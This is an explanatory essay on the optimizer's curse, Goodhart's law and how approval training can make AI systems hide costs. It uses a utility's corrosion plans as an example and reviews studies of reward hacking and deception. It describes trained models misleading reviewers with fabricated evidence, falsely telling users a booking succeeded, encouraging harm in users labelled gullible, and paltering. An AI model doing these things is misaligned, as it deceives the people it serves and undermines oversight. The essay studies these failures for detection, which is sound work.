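*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers a decision maker who estimates the value of several options and chooses the one with the highest estimate. The estimates are *unbiased*, meaning that the errors for any given option average zero. The chosen option is still worth less than its estimate on average, because an option is more likely to be chosen when its estimate is too high.

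*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that compares the option that looks best with the one that is best. The option that looks best has an estimate at least as high and a true value no higher, so its overestimation is at least as large. Which option is best doesn't depend on the estimates, so that option's overestimation averages zero. The average overestimation of the option that looks best therefore can't be below zero, and in practice it is above.

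If the options all have the same true value and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options and 1.54 with ten. Equal values are the worst case, because the errors alone determine the choice. With three options worth −1, 0 and 1, the expected disappointment falls to 0.54, and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. The original article gave 0.22 for that case, but a reader found a mistake and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figure in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*.

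Errors that all the options share do less harm. If the reviewer uses the same wrong price for digging up a street in every relining plan, the mistake shifts the estimated costs of all those plans together and can't make one rank above another.

### The best of 10, 100 and 1,000

Recipes usually differ in true value as well. Suppose the true value and the reviewer's error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reviewer sees only their sum. An average recipe has a true value of 0, and one unit might be a million dollars a year. Because true value and error vary equally, on average half of a recipe's apparent advantage is real and half is error.

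Let *m*ₙ be the expected highest of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. The judged values have a standard deviation of √2, so the winner's expected judged value is √2 · *m*ₙ. Half of that, *m*ₙ / √2, is overestimation.

| Options compared | *m*ₙ | Winner's judged value | Winner's true value | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
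| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

Searching still helps here. On average, the best-looking of 100 recipes is 1.77 better than a randomly chosen one, although the reviewer expects it to be 3.55 better. Individual winners vary around these averages. With ten options, the overestimation has a standard deviation of about 0.8, so roughly one winner in eight will fall short of the reviewer's estimate by 2 or more even if nobody hides anything.

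For other spreads, let σ_V be the standard deviation of the true values and σ_X that of the errors. The expected overestimation is then

*m*ₙ · σ_X² / √(σ_V² + σ_X²).

Halving the reviewer's errors reduces the overestimate for the best of 100 options from 1.77 to 0.56. To use the formula, the utility needs to estimate both spreads and count every option, including any discarded before the reviewer saw them.

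### Shortfalls without deception

Selection alone can make projects cost more and deliver less than forecast on average, even when every forecast is honest, because projects with optimistic forecasts are more likely to be built. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) show this for human planners in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*. Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues had found the same pattern in transport projects and concluded that promoters must be misrepresenting them, since honest mistakes would cancel out. But honest mistakes cancel out only when the average includes all the proposed projects, even those that were never built.

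Eliasson and Fosgerau use 461 investments that competed for a place in a Swedish transport plan to show how selection alone can produce cost overruns and benefit shortfalls. They treat the listed costs and benefits as true, add random forecasting errors, and pick the 100 projects with the best apparent ratio of benefit to cost. Plausible errors produce large overruns and shortfalls among those 100. A stricter cutoff makes the bias larger, yet the selected projects still do much better than a random choice. Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception too, but they object to inferring it from the average shortfall.

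The same effect occurs when AI developers rank their own systems. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied the scores of 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks. Two models tied for the lead at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues repeatedly resampled the tasks and ranked the models again, and estimated that selection alone had inflated the top score by 0.9 percentage points. That is small, but it is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025.

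Selection inflates scores much more when the test is small. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models rewrite their own instructions and keep any rewrite that scored better on a fixed set of questions. Nobody had trained the models to make a rewrite look better than it was. At the end, the score on those questions exceeded accuracy on separate questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 when it had 256. The loop reused the same questions for many rounds, so these figures reflect accumulated selection rather than a single choice.

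### When unseen costs grow with visible benefits

The calculation above assumed that the reviewer's errors are unrelated to how good a recipe is. That may be wrong for additives. A stronger dose protects more pipe but also puts more of the chemical into the wastewater, so the recipes with the largest visible benefit may also have the largest unseen cost.

Suppose the reviewer ranks recipes by visible benefit alone, which again has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each unit of visible benefit brings β units of unseen cost on average, so a recipe with visible benefit *b* is worth (1 − β)*b* on average. The recipe with the highest visible benefit among *n* is worth (1 − β)*m*ₙ on average.

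| Options compared | Visible benefit of the winner | True value if β = 0.5 | True value if β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | −0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | −1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | −1.62 |

If β is 0.5, each extra recipe the utility considers still improves the expected result, but by less and less. If β is 1.5, each extra recipe makes the expected result worse, and the utility would do better to choose one at random. The reviewer sees the same visible benefit of 2.51 in both cases.

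The earlier calculation is also a case of β = 0.5, because half of each unit of judged value was error. β stays below 1 as long as true value and error are independent and normal. It exceeds 1 only if errors raise the judged value of worse recipes sufficiently more than that of better ones. This is most likely when whatever makes an option look good also does the damage, as a heavy dose might, though selection still acts only on judged value.

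### Forms of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can diverge from the goal it stands for.

- *Regressional*: choosing a high measure also chooses a high error. This is the optimizer's curse, and Manheim and Garrabrant say no inexact measure can avoid it.
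- *Extremal*: the search reaches options so unusual that the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds.
- *Causal*: an intervention changes the measure without the expected effect on the goal. Their simplest example is a teacher who alters test scores, which teaches the students nothing.
- *Adversarial*: another agent with different goals exploits the measure.

Selection alone can produce the regressional and extremal forms. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, calls the regressional form the easiest to beat because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. In the example with equal spreads, the reviewer would halve every recipe's judged advantage. This gives the utility a realistic budget but doesn't change which recipe ranks first.

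The extremal form is harder to anticipate. Suppose β is 0.5, but any recipe with a visible benefit above 2 also overloads the sewage works, at an extra cost of 2. The best-looking of ten recipes is worth 0.36 on average, so a trial of that size would suggest that searching works. But the best-looking of 100 is worth −0.55 on average, because 90% of such searches end with a recipe whose visible benefit is above 2. Marketing worlds are an extreme version of this problem.

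Learned concealment doesn't fit neatly under any one heading. A system that leaves the sewage works out of a description raises the rating without changing the plan, much like the teacher altering the scores. The closest match in the adversarial group is what Manheim and Garrabrant call a *cobra effect*, after the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. A regulator sets an incentive, and the agent finds a way to earn it that the regulator hadn't considered. Approval training sets such an incentive, but the system doesn't need a goal of its own to respond to it.

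Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, makes a similar point about three ways to optimize a language model: training its weights, picking the best of several outputs, and rewriting its prompt. The optimizer doesn't need any representation of the evaluator's weakness in these cases, since keeping whatever scores well is enough to exploit it.

Wahi calculates an example with five possible outputs and simplified stand-ins for the three methods. One scorer overrates two poor outputs that are rare. With selection, true quality rises from 0.31 to about 0.68 and then falls toward 0.10 as the number of outputs to pick from grows. The stand-in for weight training peaks at about 0.67 and ends at 0.40, while the stand-in for prompting, which has fewer ways to change the outputs, ends at 0.60. But with a scorer that overrates a poor output that is already common, the stand-in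 for prompting falls to 0.04. Wahi concludes that no method is safest in general. So a utility can't assume it is safe just because it only picks among outputs and never trains the system.

### Where normal distributions mislead

The calculations so far assume normal distributions, in which very large errors are extremely rare. Real errors may be *heavy-tailed*, with occasional enormous ones. A search through many options then tends to select one with an enormous error, and that option may be no better than average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if errors are independent of true value and have much heavier tails, selecting for ever higher scores gains nothing in the limit over the system's ordinary output. If the errors are light-tailed and independent, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected outputs keeps rising.

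*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the case where true value has an upper limit, a more realistic assumption for a corrosion plan.

| Error in the rating | True value of the winner as the search grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Keeps rising toward the best possible |
| Laplace (somewhat heavier tails) | Rises, then levels off |
| Heavy-tailed | Eventually returns to the average option |
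| Normal, but largest for bad options | Can fall below the average option |

Only the last row describes errors that depend on true value. A reviewer who judges ordinary plans well but guesses wildly about terrible ones would fit it. Kwa and colleagues note that error and true value don't seem to be independent in practice, so knowing that errors are light-tailed isn't enough reassurance.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) gives a more optimistic result: picking the best of *n* outputs avoids the severe form of the problem for a broad class of heavy tails, because the expected score can grow only slowly with *n*. This limits how high the score can climb, but doesn't show that true value rises with it. Gui and colleagues find that some errors in the same class return the winner's true value to average. *On Goodhart's law, with an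 application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) likewise finds that the tail of the gap between measure and goal determines whether too much optimization is useless or harmful.

In actual reward models, the worst cases seem uncommon. The two models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked mostly light-tailed. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers, choosing from up to 32 answers. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average, and all six involved writing code. One reward model gave its best results when choosing between two answers, while three others made results worse even with only two. Costs that surface months later are harder to check than code, so these results are weak evidence of how often a reviewer of long-term plans would encounter the problem.

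Ordinary accuracy figures can miss the effect of selection, because a large search depends almost entirely on the highest ratings. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% of the rating distribution nearly half the time. Gui and colleagues warn against assuming a search that helped with 32 candidates will still help with 1,000.

### Drawing proposals at random

The optimizer's curse arises only when someone chooses proposals by their ratings, so a random sample avoids it. The utility has the system write proposals for ordinary requests and draws the sample before anyone ranks them. Reviewers rate the sampled proposals in the usual way. Specialists who haven't seen the ratings then work out what each plan would cost, and the utility calculates how much the ratings overestimated the plans on average.

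This average should be close to zero if selection explains the whole shortfall, and positive if the system has learned to conceal costs, because that tendency is present in every draw and not just in the winners. But an optimistic reviewer also produces a positive average for any system, so the utility needs the same measurement for the same system before approval training.

The table gives invented figures for a reviewer who is too generous by 0.4 and a system whose training adds 0.6. The last column uses the same spreads as before.

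| Cause | Random draws before approval training | Random draws after | Best-looking of ten after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection only | 0 | 0 | 1.09 |
| Optimistic reviewer | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.49 |
| Learned concealment | 0 | 0.6 | 1.69 |
| Both | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.09 |

The change between the two columns of random draws distinguishes an optimistic reviewer from a concealing system. The winners alone would not, because 1.49 and 1.69 are too close to tell apart without a great many cases.

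Wahi recommends the same subtraction. Subtracting the original system's gap between average score and average true quality from the optimized system's gap shows whether the scorer was wrong from the start or optimization amplified its errors. In the example where the scorer overrates a common output, the gap is 0.44 for the original system and 0.83 after the prompt changes, so optimization accounts for only 0.39 of the 0.83.

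Many AI products generate several drafts and return the highest-scoring one, so even a randomly drawn output has already been selected. For a fair comparison, the utility has to switch this off or ask the developer for the raw drafts. The same reviewers should rate both sets without knowing which system wrote them, and the requests should match. If the developer changed other things between the two versions, the difference can't be attributed to approval training alone.

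If errors have a standard deviation of 1, 100 draws from each version will estimate the difference to within about 0.3 in either direction, which is enough to detect the 0.6 in the table. But a sample of that size can easily miss rare, enormous errors. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 gets a rating that is 50 too high. A sample of 100 will contain no such proposals about 90% of the time, while a search through 1,000 will find at least one 63% of the time and probably choose it. A near-zero average in a random sample is therefore good evidence against widespread concealment, but weak evidence that the top-rated proposal is safe.

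## Comparing systems before and after training on approval

Comparing randomly chosen proposals from before and after approval training can show whether the reviewer is too optimistic or the system has learned to conceal costs. Several research groups have made similar comparisons with language models, using a measure of quality other than approval. Small details of the setup matter a lot, because a system that lacks information can look just like one that has learned to mislead.

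### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose the utility's reviewers rate proposals from both versions of its system, and engineers work out what each plan is really worth. Let Δ*A* be the rise in the average rating from the earlier version to the later one, and Δ*Q* the rise in average true value. The share of the gain in ratings that has no matching gain in value is

1 − Δ*Q* / Δ*A*.

If ratings rise by 2 and true value by 0.5, the share of the rating gain that isn't real is 75%. A share of 0% means the whole gain was real. A share above 100% means the plans got worse while their ratings improved.

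A neater layout can raise ratings too, so a large share doesn't prove that the system hides costs. A narrower test uses only the requests where both versions proposed a bad plan. If reviewers approve the later version's bad plans more often, its mistakes have become harder to notice.

Both versions also need enough information to find a good plan, and the training ratings must depend at least partly on whether the plan is good. If either condition fails, true value can't rise much, and any gain in ratings will look like persuasion. A third version, trained on the engineers' figures instead of approval, is a helpful control. If it improves, the training method works and the task leaves room for improvement.

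### People approved more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran this comparison with human reviewers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In a reading task, the system chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers had the right answers to the reading questions and an average of 34 tests for each program, so they could measure correctness without relying on the reviewers.

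Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, judged the reading answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each one and could run their own tests. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after training, and the researchers paid both groups more for correct judgments.

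For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one version with a reward model that imitated people's judgments of such arguments, and another with a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare the replies of two AI systems. For programming, the system earned a reward when its program passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the students' own testing, since they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

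| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three, so almost none of the gain in approval reflected better quality. The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong. Reviewers had not become lazier, since they used the full three minutes on answers to reading questions from both versions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained system.

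The reviewers' comments suggest that both versions made up evidence for wrong answers, but that the trained version's evidence was more convincing, while the earlier version's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. The trained version's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so reviewers relied on running tests instead of reading the code. In one example, the trained version's program passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier version's program passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the reviewer's first test.

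Wen and colleagues also trained control versions rewarded only for correct outputs. Their outputs were correct more often, and reviewers' approval of wrong outputs increased much less than under the imperfect rewards. This suggested that the training code worked and that the imperfect rewards caused the misleading outputs.

### What the system had been able to read

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and reran one of the reading experiments. Passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), but the training code kept only about the first 482. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check whether each shortened story still contained enough to settle the question. By this check, 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions could not be settled.

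The reward model had even less information, because it received the question, the two answers and the system's argument but not the story. It could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it against the text. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the system ended up giving the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The version that Wen and colleagues published as their starting point already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

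Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the system and the reward model. The original system, Llama 2, could not take in that much text, so they replaced it with the newer Llama 3.1. They also had the system reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. With these changes, reward and accuracy rose together. Accuracy after training exceeded 70%. In the original experiment it was about 50%, the same as guessing between two answers.

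A further run withheld the story text again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. However, the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, and Chandna and colleagues did not determine whether the newer model or the new instructions had removed it. The missing text therefore explains why the original system failed to become more accurate, but it may not explain all of its behavior.

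Wen and colleagues replied that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because real evaluators don't have time to check long documents. They said that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They never instructed the system to deceive or directly rewarded deception, and they still regard the misleading behavior as unintended.

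The point about evaluators has some merit, since nobody can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes. But unlike the reward model, the reviewers in the study could at least search the passage for a quotation. The argument also doesn't justify withholding most of the story from the system that had to answer the question. The control version doesn't resolve this, because its reward came from the correct answers, not from a judge who had never seen the text.

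Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so it remains unknown whether people would also approve more wrong answers from the corrected system. They also did not rerun the programming experiment or the version with the task-specific reward model, which was missing the same information. In the programming experiment, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the result. That makes the programming result the better remaining evidence, although it comes from ten reviewers and just reaches statistical significance (*p* = 0.049).

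The reading experiment resembles an unmodeled cost. Neither the system nor the reward model had the necessary facts, just as neither the utility's system nor its reviewer had the discharge data. The system had very little to read, but observers could easily take its lack of progress as a sign that it had learned to persuade people instead of reading more carefully. Training does seem to have taught it to argue well for a guess, though it didn't know the answer. Demanding candor could at best have produced "I can't tell from this text," while supplying the text produced correct answers.

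A utility can run the same check before it blames training. It can give a specialist a sample of requests and exactly the files the system received, and ask whether those files are enough to find the cost. It can do the same with whatever the raters saw.

### When users' reactions become the reward

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied training on user reactions, such as a thumbs-up, instead of ratings from paid annotators. The critics of the reading experiment, who included Carroll, accepted that feedback can reward misleading people but doubted that the experiment measured how often this happens in ordinary training.

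Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already gone through safety training and behaved well in nearly all their scenarios. Other language models played the users. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained Llama on the ones these simulated users had rated best and worst.

In one scenario, a user asks the system to book a trip, but the booking software returns an error that only the system can see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the system mentioned the error. After training, it often told them the booking had gone through. At other times it continued as if it had never tried to book, or suggested that the trip might not be a good idea.

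The missing-information problem does not arise here because the error message was in the text the system processed. The message also gave the researchers an independent record of what had happened. Of these experiments, this is the closest to learned concealment with knowledge. In another scenario, users asked whether to take a harmful step such as skipping essential medication, and the trained system learned to leave out the negative consequences.

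This can happen even when ratings are good on average. In a version of the experiment with simulated therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The system's input included notes describing each user with words such as "gullible" or "independent." The system learned to encourage harmful behavior in the 2% and continued to give suitable advice to almost everyone else.

A before-and-after comparison can easily miss a pattern like this. A random sample of 100 users would include two from the vulnerable group on average, and none about 13% of the time. If the utility's system is told who will review each proposal, average results could hide a problem that appears only in proposals sent to the one reviewer who never asks about wastewater, so the utility should break down its results by reviewer.

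Standard tests did not reliably reveal the problem either. The trained systems often scored about the same as the original on public tests for flattery and toxic language. Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety examples, making up as much as 75% of the training data. This improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior. They also used a language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data. In the booking scenario, this stopped the system from falsely claiming success, but it then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to recognize as a fault.

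The users were simulated, and the researchers chose scenarios in which they expected trouble. In most of the experiments, every user gave feedback that rewarded bad behavior. The results show what training can teach under those conditions, but not how common the problem is among real users.

### Statements that mislead without being false

A system can talk someone out of a trip without saying anything false. Such paltering, or misleading someone with true statements, is harder to measure than lying because fact-checking each sentence won't reveal it.

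In the simulated shop of Liang and colleagues, training on customer satisfaction increased paltering by 57.8%, and the share of responses that earned the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%. The same systems also paltered more on tasks outside the shop, but the increase was much smaller, at 7.9% on 2,400 scenarios covering many kinds of assistant and 4.1% on political questions.

The frequencies are somewhat uncertain because people disagree about which statements are misleading. Agreement among human raters scored between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers used a language model to label the responses, and it matched the majority of human raters in 70% to 90% of cases. They estimated the harm from customers' purchase decisions, which are a firmer measure. A utility could likewise ask reviewers to choose between plans after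 reading descriptions from each version of the system, and compare the value of the plans they choose.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two language models, each with about 8 billion parameters, to compete for an audience with sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated readers compared pairs of messages, and the models learned from the ones most readers preferred. Another language model compared each message with its source, such as a product description or news article, and flagged misleading or harmful content. After training, flagged content was more common in nine of the ten combinations of model, training method and type of harm that El and Zou highlighted.

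Some of their headline figures make small changes look large. They report a 14% rise in deceptive sales pitches from one system, but the rate only went from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in a test set of 1,024 products, which could be chance. The 188.6% rise in false or misleading claims on social media is more substantial, with the rate going from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. But the other system's rate on the same task fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

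El and Zou also asked people to choose between sales pitches from before and after training. People preferred the later pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The share of flagged pitches had risen by only a third of a percentage point, so much of the gain must have come from changes that the check did not flag. Some of these may have been harmless improvements in the writing, while others may have been selective description, which a search for false statements tends to miss. We can't tell which, because the experiment didn't measure how satisfied buyers were later.

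### Why some faults grow and others don't

Approval training made some faults far more common in these experiments and left others almost unchanged. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a mathematical condition for when training makes a fault more common. The paper studies *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, but the result applies to any feature of a system's output.

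In their model, training scales the probability of each possible output in proportion to *e*^(β*r*), where *r* is the output's reward and β measures how strongly training pushes toward high rewards. A feature becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with *e*^(β*r*) among the starting system's outputs. Under light training, this condition simplifies to outputs with the feature earning a higher average reward than outputs without it.

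Suppose the utility's system leaves the sewage works out of 30% of its early drafts, and all drafts are otherwise alike. Training multiplies the odds of an omission by *e* to the power of (β × the extra reward for omitting the cost). With β at 0.5, the results are as follows.

| Drafts that omit the cost before training | Extra rating for omitting it | Drafts that omit it afterward |
|---|---|---|
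| 30% | 3 | 66% |
| 30% | 1 | 41% |
| 30% | 0 | 30% |
| 30% | −1 | 21% |
| 1% | 3 | 4% |

Omitting a cost earns an extra rating of 3 from reviewers who allow 3 for unlisted costs, 1 from those who allow 5, and 0 from those who allow 6. A reviewer who allows 7 rates an omission lower than an honest description, so omissions become rarer. The last row shows that a rare habit grows slowly at first, even when it earns a large reward.

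Under strong training, a few omissions with exceptionally high ratings may make the exponential weight favor omission, even if omission lowers the average rating. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for picking the best of several drafts. Their model assumes that training finds the ideal balance between earning reward and staying close to the starting system, which real training only approximates. In their experiments, though, the measured difference in reward predicted the direction of the change.

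### Paying for confidence and paying for caution

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, show the difference between faults that a reward model encourages and faults that it merely overlooks. They compare the reward model to a regulator and the system in training to a company seeking its favors. They measured quality with two stronger reward models, which they checked against judgments by other language models. The stronger models had ranked the answers used to train the smaller reward models, but their scores were not part of the systems' reward.

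They trained two small systems, one from the Qwen family of language models and one from the Llama family. They trained each with a Qwen-based reward model in some runs and a Llama-based one in others. These two smaller reward models were equally accurate, and their training data came from the same pool. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in reward had no matching gain in quality. Quality mostly leveled off instead of falling.

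Wang and colleagues then asked each system about 300 things that don't exist, such as a law with an invented name. An honest system would say it couldn't verify them. The researchers also asked 300 ordinary factual questions, sometimes with a hint that a wrong answer was right. The last column of the table shows how much the hint increased wrong answers, counting only responses that chose either the right answer or the suggested wrong one.

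| System and reward model | Invented details | Left ordinary questions unanswered | Increase after a wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 83% | 10% | 57 points |
| Llama, before training | 95% | 21% | 64 points |
| Qwen, trained with Qwen | 97% | 10% | 49 points |
| Llama, trained with Qwen | 100% | 10% | 67 points |
| Qwen, trained with Llama | 17% | 67% | 52 points |
| Llama, trained with Llama | 30% | 98% | 60 points |

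Both systems invented details most of the time even before training, so the Qwen reward model mostly strengthened an existing habit. It had scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations higher than honest uncertainty. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to signs of diligence, and the systems trained with it learned to explain how one might look up an answer instead of giving it. They invented details much less often, but their rate of correct answers to ordinary questions also fell, from 41% to 21% for the Qwen system and from 35% to 2% for the Llama system. A comparable system at the utility might respond to every request with a list of recommended studies and no plan.

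Comparing the rewards for two kinds of answer can fail to predict what training does. On the untrained Llama system's answers, the Llama reward model scored invention 0.56 standard deviations above honest uncertainty, yet invention fell from 95% to 30% after training, probably because advice on how to look something up scored higher than either. Predicting the effect of training therefore requires comparing the reward for a fault with the rewards for all common alternatives, not just the honest answer.

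Reward models may also favor things that people don't. In tests of several surface features, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that models trained to predict preferences disagreed with most human raters in 39.4% of cases. The features correlated at +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. A habit that a developer's reward model encouraged may therefore irritate the utility's reviewers instead of fooling them, which is a good reason to have those reviewers do the ratings in a before-and-after comparison.

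### What a flat rate suggests about the cause

Neither reward model scored answers that followed a wrong hint much higher or lower. The difference was between −0.21 and +0.18 standard deviations, although the stronger reward models scored those answers 0.40 to 1.43 lower. The systems followed wrong hints before training and still did afterward, but the tendency grew by no more than a few points in any combination. Wang and colleagues suspect that it would grow with a reward model that favors agreement, as the theory of Shapira and colleagues also predicts.

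Comparing a system before and after training on approval can help distinguish unmodeled costs from learned concealment. If nobody has modeled the cost to the sewage works, option B and the harmless option C get the same rating, so plans like B should appear about as often after training as before. But if the system has the discharge data, leaving the cost out earns 3 extra points, so training should make omissions more common.

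A utility can therefore decide what to fix first by tracking how often a type of hidden cost appears in successive versions of a system. If the rate stays flat, that cost probably doesn't affect the ratings, and the utility should start by finding the missing information. If the rate climbs, something in the ratings is encouraging the increase, and the utility should start with the ratings.

There are exceptions in both directions. A rate may stay flat because it was already close to 100%, as with the Llama system's invented details, or because the "before" version had already learned the habit from an earlier round of approval training. A rate may climb because the cost comes with a benefit reviewers can see. If they prefer plans that protect more pipe, training will favor heavier doses, even if the system never omits anything from a description. Comparing only plans with the same visible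 benefit would help separate this effect from a reward for omission.

Wang and colleagues tested the effects of reward only on systems with 1 to 2 billion parameters, but they also looked for visible habits in three published series of larger models. In all three, the use of formatting such as headings and lists rose by 15 to 24 percentage points when developers trained the models on preferences. It then stayed level during a final stage that rewarded only answers a program could check. A utility whose supplier provides the intermediate versions of a system can compare them in the same way to find the stage at which omitted costs became more common.

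## Finding out whether the system knew of the cost

A rising rate of omitted costs suggests that the ratings are causing the omissions, but the utility can't tell from the rate whether the system had any information about the sewage works when it proposed option B. The utility needs to know that before choosing between questioning the system and commissioning a study.

### The informed oversight problem

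To reward a system correctly, an overseer must be able to learn the relevant facts that the system has learned. This is the informed oversight problem that Dai and Christiano were discussing. *Informed oversight*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, states it more exactly. Let *U*(*y*) be the true value of a system's output *y*, and *R*(*y*) the reward the overseer gives it. *R*(*y*) is an *efficient* estimate of *U*(*y*) relative to the system if nothing the system knows would let it predict whether the estimate is too high or too low. If the estimate is efficient, then from the system's point of view, seeking reward is the same as seeking true value.

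An efficient estimate can still be wrong. When nobody had the discharge data, the reviewer's allowance of 3 was too small for option B, but the system couldn't have predicted the error from the information it had. With the discharge data in its files, it could have predicted that the reviewer would overestimate B by 3.

An overseer may be more intelligent than a system and still be unable to reward it efficiently. In one of Arbital's examples, a system solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and hands over part of its answer. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but may find a different solution, and so can't tell whether the part belongs to any complete solution. In another example, the overseer wants pictures of cats that contain no secret messages. In a comment on the entry, Christiano pointed out that the Sudoku system can justify its answer by showing the rest of it, whereas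 a short proof can show that a picture contains a message but not that it contains none. It is then difficult to get the arguments against an output from the system that produced it. Costs are like the secret messages, because the discharge data can prove that a plan has a cost, but no single document can prove that it has none.

Christiano also told Dai that an overseer only has to find out what facts the model knows. The overseer doesn't have to fully understand what the model does or judge whether it is malign. He gave the example of linear regression, which fits a simple formula to data. It probably knows nothing its user doesn't, even though designing the same formula by hand would be much harder. The utility likewise needs to find out whether the system had connected the additive with an expense at the sewage works, but it doesn't need to trace how the system chose a dose.

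### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) restates the problem as training a model to answer questions honestly. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, and carries out the series whose predicted video looks best to people. Some series would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. A model that predicts the resulting video correctly must have represented the tampering somewhere, as *latent knowledge*, even though the video doesn't show it.

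One remedy is to add a *reporter*, a part of the model that answers questions, and train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answers. But two kinds of reporter would do equally well in that training. A *direct translator* puts what the model has represented into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when the video would fool the person. If the people who supply the training answers make mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better. Asked whether option B will cost the sewage works anything, a direct translator with the discharge data would answer yes, and a human simulator would answer no.

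Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that this difficulty is general. No training strategy that gives feedback only on a system's behavior can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem doesn't show that dishonest answers are likely, but it does mean that a good record on questions people could check doesn't establish honesty on questions they couldn't.

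Friedl and colleagues also point out that two parties can have the same data without having the same knowledge. A drone's operator may receive the same laser measurements as the AI that flies it but be unable to interpret them. Similarly, a reviewer with the full discharge files may not see what they imply for option B.

### Asking the system that wrote the proposal

The easiest step is to ask the system, in the same session, what is wrong with its plan. The answer should not affect the plan's rating. Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* considers a scheme that rewards a system for the overseer's rating plus the informativeness of its explanation. Under this scheme, a good explanation can lower the rating. Disclosing the sewage works takes 3 points off option B, so the bonus for informativeness would have to exceed 3 for disclosure to raise the system's reward.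 But Christiano noted in his comment on the Arbital entry that, if the bonus is large, a system that also picks the action will favor actions that give it a lot to explain. The utility can avoid both problems by fixing the rating before it asks and by leaving the answer out of any later approval training.

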